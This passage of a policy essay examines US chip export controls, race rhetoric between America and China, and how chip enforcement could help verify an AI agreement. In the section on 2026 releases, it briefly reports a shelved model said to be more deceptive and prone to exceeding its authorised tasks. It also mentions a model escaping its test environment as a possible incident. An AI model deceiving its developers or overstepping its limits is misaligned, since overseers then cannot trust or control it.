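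Controls can give safety work more time only if A and C both slow down. Suppose they agree to wait ten months each. With controls, A arrives in month 33 and C in month 35, both ahead of B. Without controls, B would arrive in month 32, and the agreement would probably collapse as soon as A and C realised this. At best, the bureau can make an agreement among American developers possible, but it can't make them agree.

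### Whether leaders slowed down in 2026

There is now some evidence on how leading AI developers behave. In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

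This was a real sacrifice, made for a safety reason by a company with close competitors, and it counts against the view that leaders never slow down. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps only a month or so longer for a new model. Jain cited the company's own standard and did not mention a lead over China, so it is doubtful that export controls influenced the decision. Withholding a release is also different from stopping development. A developer can shelve a model and still use it, or what it learned from it, to build the next one, much like the company in Texas.

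Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the public gap of seven or eight months understates how far ahead the American companies are. The dangerous capability may also already exist inside the companies, where delaying release does little to reduce the risk of losing control of it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

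Six days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raising each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal is roughly the agreement between A and C, and OpenAI would have to give something up under it.

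The proposal needs a measure of ability that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which it doesn't capture well.

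An offer to collaborate and a dispute about how to measure progress fall far short of a pause, which Google and the other large developers would also have to join. If they did, the gap with China would roughly limit how long they could all pause. With a gap of seven or eight months, they could pause for about half a year before a Chinese developer caught up. If Moonshot's forecast is right and its releases slow to one a year, the limit would be longer, partly because of the November rule.

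## Whether chip controls feed an AI race

The last premise in the case for an alliance is that chip controls do not speed up a race between states more than they slow it. This matters because a longer lead does little for safety if the leader also feels more pressure to hurry. China has retaliated against the controls with trade measures, but there is little sign that the controls have made its government pursue more powerful AI faster. The belief that America is in a race has probably done more harm, mostly to safety policy in Washington, and the controls are only one source of that belief.

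### A race and a race narrative

Two sides are in a race when each speeds up because the other does. A race narrative describes AI as a contest between states that one side must win, and people use it to justify speed. Either can exist without the other. Two governments could race in secret while their leaders talked about cooperation, and a senator can invoke a race against a country that isn't racing.

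*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of an actual AI race, which could tempt developers to cut corners, and the dangers of the race narrative itself. The paper treated the narrative as having some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the AI race. It concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that China is not racing but American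 companies are, mainly against each other.

The evidence about China is fairly good. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The strategy aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not pooled the country's chips, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

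This evidence is mostly about the Chinese government, but the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government that is not racing today could also start next year. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races already under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. The race among companies is much easier to show, because the United States has declared a race while the Chinese government has mostly talked about adopting the technology.

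### When racing pays

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the two countries face a trust dilemma, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that many people in Washington assume, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. It starts from the assumptions of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Under those assumptions, a race could provoke a war, because the losing side would have a reason to attack first. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, or one that gives whoever controls it enough power to undermine democracy at home. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody races, and should race only if it expects the other side to.

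Suppose China values the four possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | America holds back | America races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4 | 1 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

If Chinese officials think America will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p to China, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. So China should hold back if p is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 4, and China would do better to race however likely America was to hold back.

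Chip controls make racing less rewarding for China because it has fewer chips to race with. If racing is now worth 2 when America holds back and 1.5 when both race, China should hold back whenever p, the probability it assigns to America holding back, is above one fifth. But Chinese officials may read the controls as a sign that America is racing, which would lower p. China should still hold back if p falls from 60% to 40%, but not if it falls to 10%. Supporters of the controls tend to focus on the reduced rewards of racing, and critics on the loss of trust.

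The main weakness of the trust-dilemma argument is that it depends on officials believing in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An official who does not fear losing control of AI will prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and so is back in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium.

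The assumption of a decisive advantage may also be wrong. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats it as one of several hidden premises that need separate support. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, doubt that the race has a finish line, since rivals copy AI methods so quickly. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

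### Chinese self-reliance

American chip controls give Chinese officials a good reason to make their own chips, because the controls show that Washington can cut off the supply of any American chip. Phenomenal World (October 2025) judged that the restrictions were "at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation" as to have contained it.

China wanted to be self-reliant well before the American chip controls of October 2022. In 2017 its State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China's push for self-reliance also doesn't always follow American restrictions. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, and Beijing responded by summoning the company over an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) expected Chinese bans on government purchases and a harder push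 for domestic technology. Loosening a control can therefore produce much the same response as tightening one, perhaps because Chinese officials assume that the United States could reimpose it.

The effect of any extra push to China's growth depends on the time horizon. Suppose the controls halve the computing power that Chinese developers have today but also raise its growth from 2.5-fold a year to threefold. Each year, China then gains a factor of 3 ÷ 2.5, or 1.2, relative to where it would have been without the controls. It makes up the lost half when 1.2^t = 2, which takes about 3.8 years, and after that it has more computing power than it would have had without them. If the controls raise growth only to 2.6-fold, catching up takes nearly 18 years.

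The second figure looks closer to the truth. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and the controls on chip-making equipment hold back the factories that self-reliance requires. This mechanism is mostly irrelevant to an advocate who expects dangerous AI within a few years, but it is a serious concern for one planning for the 2040s.

Controls could also speed up AI everywhere by pushing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that Chinese developers were "racing along other axes of progress", including efficiency. Their methods also spread outside China. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had built it, according to Arbel and Tokson. American developers also look for cheaper ways to train models, so they would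 probably have found most of these methods anyway, but the chip shortage may have led to some being found earlier.

### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

The bureau's clearest provocation had little to do with AI chips. Until 2025, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually buy American goods freely if the subsidiary itself was not listed, so a company could avoid the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary.

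On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule to stop this. Exports to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations would need the same licences as exports to its owners. The rule added listed owners' shares together, so it covered a Chinese electronics maker owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. American exporters would have to find out who owned their customers, often from poor records. The rule brought thousands of Chinese companies under American licensing at once.

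China already had leverage because it mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. It had begun controlling exports of some of them in April 2025, during a fight over tariffs. On 9 October, nine days after the BIS rule, it announced much broader controls, under which foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even for some goods made outside China, if they contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China's commerce ministry would review case by case any exports for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. China also adopted its own 50% ownership test.

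President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. On 12 October the ministry defended its measures by listing actions the United States had taken since the September trade talks in Madrid, including the affiliates rule. At Busan on 30 October, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October measures.

The suspensions came up for renewal in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the rule on hold until 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) described as breathing room for the truce. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension by two months on 9 November. Both sides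 could have let their controls take effect again but chose a short delay.

China has also retaliated directly against a chip control. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need and added about 140 companies to the Entity List. The next day, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chip makers use gallium and germanium. Beijing also suspended that ban as part of the truce. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

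China last extended the suspension about a week after BIS issued its rule on rented computing power and a day after BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Beijing may have decided before either event, and it may still respond in January, but retaliation against chip controls is not automatic.

Retaliation also differs from racing. If China had carried out its October 2025 measures, American and allied chip makers would have had more trouble getting materials, and AI development would probably have slowed. But the episode did make BIS more timid. The bureau gave up a rule that closed an obvious loophole, then went months without adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. For advocates of strict controls, this timidity is at least as worrying as a race.

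The greater danger is that a trade fight turns into a military one. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls push China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Nobody can test this escalation theory against the historical record because no such conflict has happened, but even a small increase in the chance of a war between nuclear powers could outweigh the benefit of delaying a Chinese model by several months.

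### How Washington uses the race

The race narrative can damage safety even if China does not respond, because people in Washington use it to argue against rules for American companies. The first sentence of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance". Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, arguing that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He was accepting the danger that worries safety advocates most, which is AI that does not do what its makers intend.

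Members of Congress from both parties talk in similar terms. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, argues that the arms-race framing has led America to sacrifice regulation at home.

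The bureau's own language is milder than that of supporters in Congress such as John Moolenaar, who spoke of a race. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology" and promised to promote the use of American technology worldwide. The announcement does not mention a race or a dangerous model.

Some people who care about safety use the same language, as Anthropic did in its 2025 submission to the bureau. In a 2024 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed an "entente" in which democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. An official who read either text could fairly conclude that safety-minded people also wanted America to win.

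It is harder to show that the controls caused any of this. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018, four years before the first big chip rule, that restrictions on American technology would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman sought billions in government funding for OpenAI by warning American spy agencies about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies that want money or light regulation would mention China whatever BIS did.

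Race rhetoric and chip controls also do not consistently go together in practice. President Biden's administration tightened the controls and, through the same bureau, proposed requiring American developers to report on safety. President Trump's administration has used stronger race language than any other but has allowed sales of the H200. Nvidia uses the race narrative to argue against the controls, claiming that America wins by selling its chips to the world.

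Legislators have sometimes supported AI safety rules despite warnings that such rules would help China. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated reason was that it judged models by their size instead of by how people used them. In 2025 advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned against letting China "get the upper hand", but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a bill.

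The race narrative matters more inside the executive branch, where a few people can decide without a vote. In September 2026, after agreeing with Xi on a channel for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Tighter chip controls might have made that excuse less convincing, since a larger lead makes caution less risky. They might equally have strengthened his sense of being in a contest. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Advocates who win chip controls by invoking China make the same tactic more useful to their opponents.

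### The debate among safety advocates

Safety advocates have argued about this question since the first chip rule, partly because some of them helped create it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that works on catastrophic risks, funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers shaped the controls. Jason Matheny, whom WIRED credited, among others, with key work on the policy, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer, a publication that partly blames this network for the race narrative, discloses that the foundation is its main funder.

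Supporters of the controls usually argue that a race exists anyway, because American companies will keep going and Chinese ones will follow, and that America cannot end it by selling China more chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment. Supporters can add that controls are one of the less dangerous ways to compete. A congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Such a program would speed up the leader directly, while chip controls do so only to the extent that American companies buy chips that would otherwise have gone to Chinese ones.

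Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan relies on too many favourable assumptions. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in America as well as one abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already argued that no race to AGI was under way despite the rhetoric, so advocates who treat one as inevitable may help to start it.

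These critics mostly object to racing and say less about chip controls. Rendall and colleagues do treat heavy secrecy and technology controls as marks of an arms race, and they count the H200 sales as evidence that America is not consistently racing. That is a fair reading of America's intentions, but the sales also give a second country more of the computing power needed to build dangerous AI, so an advocate can oppose both racing and the sales.

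Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, criticises the combination of maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial abroad, which is easier to criticise than chip controls alone. Some advocates accept that criticism and keep the controls. They think the United States can deny China a few dangerous capabilities and still cooperate on others, as long as the government drops the talk of victory. In a 2023 essay for Time, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice for everyone, even if they sprint only because a neighbour might. By that analogy, slowing China with chip controls may be sensible, but it doesn't make it safe for the United States to race ahead.

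Chinese researchers tend to argue that Americans misunderstand China. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks China's focus on spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and few advanced chips. Ng also thinks that framing AI as a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Prominent scientists such as Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao believe that true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If they are right, the advanced chips that export controls deny China are less decisive than Washington assumes.

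The narrative can also weaken the people in China whom advocates would most like to help. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint was about America's stated aim of dominance, which Washington could drop without exporting more chips.

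### The same control with two justifications

The Commerce Department could have explained its November 2026 limit on rented computing power in two ways. It could have said that nobody should train a very powerful model without testing it, and that the department cannot yet check what Chinese companies do with rented chips. Or it could have said that America must win the AI race. The text of the rule would be the same under either explanation, and a Chinese developer could rent about 760 H100s from a data centre before the operator needed a licence.

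| | Justified by safety | Justified by dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power the developer can rent | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reason to buy Huawei's chips | Strong | Strong, since relief is unlikely |
| What China could do to end the control | Agree to tests and inspections | Nothing, short of falling behind for good |
| What follows for American developers | They should be tested too | They should go faster |
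| Use to a Chinese official who favours caution | Some | None |

A chip rule has much the same physical effects whatever reason a government gives for it. Moonshot would still have lost its overseas chips, and data centres in Asia would still be looking for American customers. But the stated reason affects what each government can ask for next. Justifying the rule on safety grounds gives negotiators something to trade and gives a senator in Washington a precedent for testing American models. Justifying it as a way to maintain dominance provides an argument against both the trade and the testing.

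China would have little reason to believe that a chip control was meant for safety if it applied only to Chinese companies. An American developer with 100,000 untested chips in Texas would be obvious evidence against that explanation. The safety justification is unlikely to persuade other countries unless the control also binds Americans in some way, or at least comes with a promise to lift it under stated conditions. Advocates of a chip control could press for both without weakening it.

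"Dominance" can also mean either a military or an economic victory, as AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out. Someone preparing for a war fought with AI will want strict controls, even on neutral countries that might leak chips, but someone who wants the world to run on American technology, as Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks did, has a reason to relax them. If advocates defend the controls in the language of victory, officials may therefore use the same language to justify selling more chips.

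### US-China talks on AI in late 2026

Chip controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking about AI. Officials from both countries held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, after two rounds of chip rules. The Chinese side complained there about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and BIS tightened its chip rules again two weeks later.

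The talks grew more ambitious under Trump. On 25 September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In their versions of the agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Three days after the agreement, China publicly called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

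The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to have a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Bessent had been one of the government's most prominent users of the race narrative before becoming its chief negotiator on shared risks. Only that spring, he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

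Bessent's Treasury Department then helped write the rule on rented computing power, which BIS released days before Trump and Xi were due to hold a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. If chip controls reliably wrecked talks, the Treasury would have been unwise to help with one then. It may have judged that China wanted the truce and the dialogue enough to put up with the rule.

As of 17 November, the promised U.S.-China exchange on AI had not taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An incident could be a model escaping its test environment or an unintended cyberattack. A government that reported one would reveal a weakness to its rival and would have to trust that rival not to exploit it.

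Chip controls may restrict how far such talks can go. China could reasonably ask for chips in return for limits on its developers, and Washington would have to decide whether it valued those limits more than withholding the chips. American officials have little practice with that trade, since they have usually exchanged chip concessions for rare earths, investment or a share of Nvidia's revenue. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by security experts, finds traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and suggests alternatives, such as a cartel that would separate military from civilian uses. Any of these would go well beyond what Trump and Xi announced in September, when they promised to talk and to warn each other but set no limits on chips or training.

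## Whether chip enforcement could help verify an agreement on AI

The people and tools that catch chip smugglers might later help show whether governments are keeping an agreement to limit AI. This is one argument for supporting BIS even if chip controls don't slow anyone down.

The argument that chip enforcement could help verify an AI agreement is good when it concerns where chips are, but weaker when it concerns what people do with them. Export enforcement also leaves out the United States, which has most of the chips.

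### What inspectors would need to know

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the checks on exported chips into three kinds. Location checks establish whether chips are still where the rules allow them, user checks establish who is really buying or renting them, and use checks establish whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose.

Verifying an agreement on AI would raise the same questions as enforcing chip controls, but they would be harder to answer. Suppose governments promised that nobody in their countries would train a model with more than 10^27 operations. Inspectors would have to find every cluster big enough to exceed that limit, learn who controlled it, and rule out undeclared runs. An export officer usually only has to establish that the chips are not in China, that no company on a restricted list is behind the order,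 and that the customer is not working on weapons.

The paper covers methods that could be running within about a year. Because BIS has few staff, the paper proposes that exporters or private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. Its ratings of how reliably each method would catch a violation are based on judgement rather than tests.

| Question | Method | Who would do it | Rating |
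|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Trace chips through sales and shipping documents | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low |
| Where? | Visit the data centre | BIS or auditor | High |
| Where? | Inspect it by live video | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Where? | Ask the owner to send in chips picked at random | BIS or auditor | High |
| Where? | Time signals to and from the chips | Chip makers, exporters and owners | High |
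| Who? | Check customers and their owners | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Who? | Audit those customer checks | Auditor, then BIS | Medium |
| What for? | Compare the stated use with the customer's business | Exporter, cloud company or auditor | Low |
| What for? | Audit how much computing power a cloud company supplied | Cloud company, then BIS or auditor | Medium |

### Inspections and returned chips

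An inspector visiting a data centre compares the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the bureau's records. Those records are a weak point because they add up past shipments and do not list what a building contains today. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring more owners to keep inventories.

Inspectors also have to check that the machines are real. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper therefore recommends confirming that equipment works and checking visitors' and guides' credentials in advance. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, so the auditor would ask staff to do unpredictable things on camera.

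BIS could also name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Suppose a data centre bought 5,000 chips and secretly sold 5% of them. If BIS asked for n chips at random, the chance that the owner still had all of them would be about 0.95^n. By asking for 59 chips, BIS would have a 95% chance of naming at least one that was missing. If the owner had sold a quarter of the chips, asking for 11 would be enough.

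Random returns would probably be a small burden, according to the paper, because data centres already replace broken chips. In one study of about 1,000 Nvidia chips, the operator replaced 0.45% a year. At that rate, the 5,000-chip data centre would replace about 23 a year, so 11 returns would be a modest addition and 59 a substantial one. Random returns are therefore best at catching the large diversions that matter most for training a leading model.

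### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server records how long the reply took. The signature identifies the chip. The delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

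greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 600 kilometres.

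A fast reply can show that a chip hasn't been moved somewhere prohibited, but a slow one only gives officials a reason to look further. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait.

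The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. It works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it misses diversion during shipping, and an owner with enough money and skill could interfere with the timing. The paper recommends using it as a first check and following up anything odd with video or a visit.

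### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

BIS suggested this kind of signal timing in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks for exported advanced chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law. The bill would allow inspections, company statements or signal timing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

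The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The working H100 version also counts against "infeasible". "Untested" is fairer, since a prototype has not had to withstand smugglers.

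Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It checks whether chips are where they should be using data reported by servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool outside the United States, and that customers could use it to prove their chips' location in BIS audits. The company gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance overhaul is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before three days of congressional hearings on the company, which may partly explain the shift.

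On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of passing, but it is not yet law.

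### Who uses the chips, and what for

For riskier sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect the names of a customer's owners, executives and subsidiaries, compare them with the government's lists of restricted companies, and use software to look for hidden links. An auditor would confirm that the exporter had done this, and BIS would compare the results with its licence and shipment records. These checks happen before a sale, so they cannot show who gets the chips afterwards.

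Nvidia has begun collecting similar information for itself, asking neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want the lists while its chips are scarce.

Finding out what customers do with the chips is harder. An auditor can ask whether a stated use fits the customer's business, so that a small biology laboratory ordering thousands of chips would attract attention. A front company with a plausible business would pass. An auditor can also estimate from a cloud company's records how much computing a customer did:

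operations = peak speed per chip × number of chips × share of peak actually used × time

A data centre can rent at most about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Running at 40% of peak for 90 days, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That total limits the size of any model the customer could have trained, but it is not evidence that the customer trained one, because the chips could have spent the time answering users' questions instead.

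The calculation also depends on the cloud company's own logs. According to the paper, most of its methods rely to some degree on the honesty of exporters or chip owners. Some of the worst uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may need too little computing power to stand out.

### Proposals that build on export controls

Export controls could also help enforce an international agreement on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology and requires most of them to accept inspections. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The rules might require companies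 to assess the risks of large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and accept data-centre audits.

The agreement would start with serial numbers and a registry of advanced chips, then add random audits and a record of each chip's movements, and later add features built into the chips. The supply chain suits the plan because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if they did not.

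Under this plan, a country's safety rules would determine its access to chips, so China could earn access by regulating its developers and letting inspectors in. That is a much better offer than BIS makes today. But President Trump has since revoked the order that required American developers to report, and the voluntary system for overseeing advanced models has secret terms, so the United States would probably not qualify.

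The nuclear treaty is also an awkward model for persuading China. It lets five recognised nuclear powers, including China, keep their weapons while others give them up. China would be unlikely to join a chip treaty that gave the United States a similar privilege but not China.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include inspectors at data centres, but only three include export controls on AI chips. One of those three, by Scher and colleagues, would gather chips into monitored facilities and stop countries outside the agreement from renting computing power. BIS's November 2026 rule does something similar to Chinese companies, for different reasons.

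### Why export checks do not transfer easily

The most obvious gap is chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States". Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so even flawless tracking of exported chips would miss most of it, including all 100,000 chips in Texas.

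Engineers could easily extend location checks to chips in the United States, because timing a signal works the same way in Texas as in Malaysia. Congress would have to give someone the authority to require the checks. The bureau's 2024 proposal would have made American companies report their largest clusters, but it never took effect. American tools would not cover Huawei's chips, and only the Chinese government could order Chinese companies to submit them to inspection.

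The evidence also has to convince people who do not trust BIS. The government keeps the details of shipments confidential for commercial and security reasons, and some smuggling cases rest on classified intelligence. This secrecy does not matter much when the government wants to stop an export, because it has to convince only its own officials and perhaps an American court. But China would want to check the evidence behind an accusation that it had broken an agreement, and American companies would not want Chinese officials to read their customer lists.

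China has little reason to see the current checks as neutral. When senators moved in July 2026 to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced this as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, it had summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in the H20 chip. Software that reports a chip's location for American government audits is likely to deepen that suspicion, even if its designers are honest.

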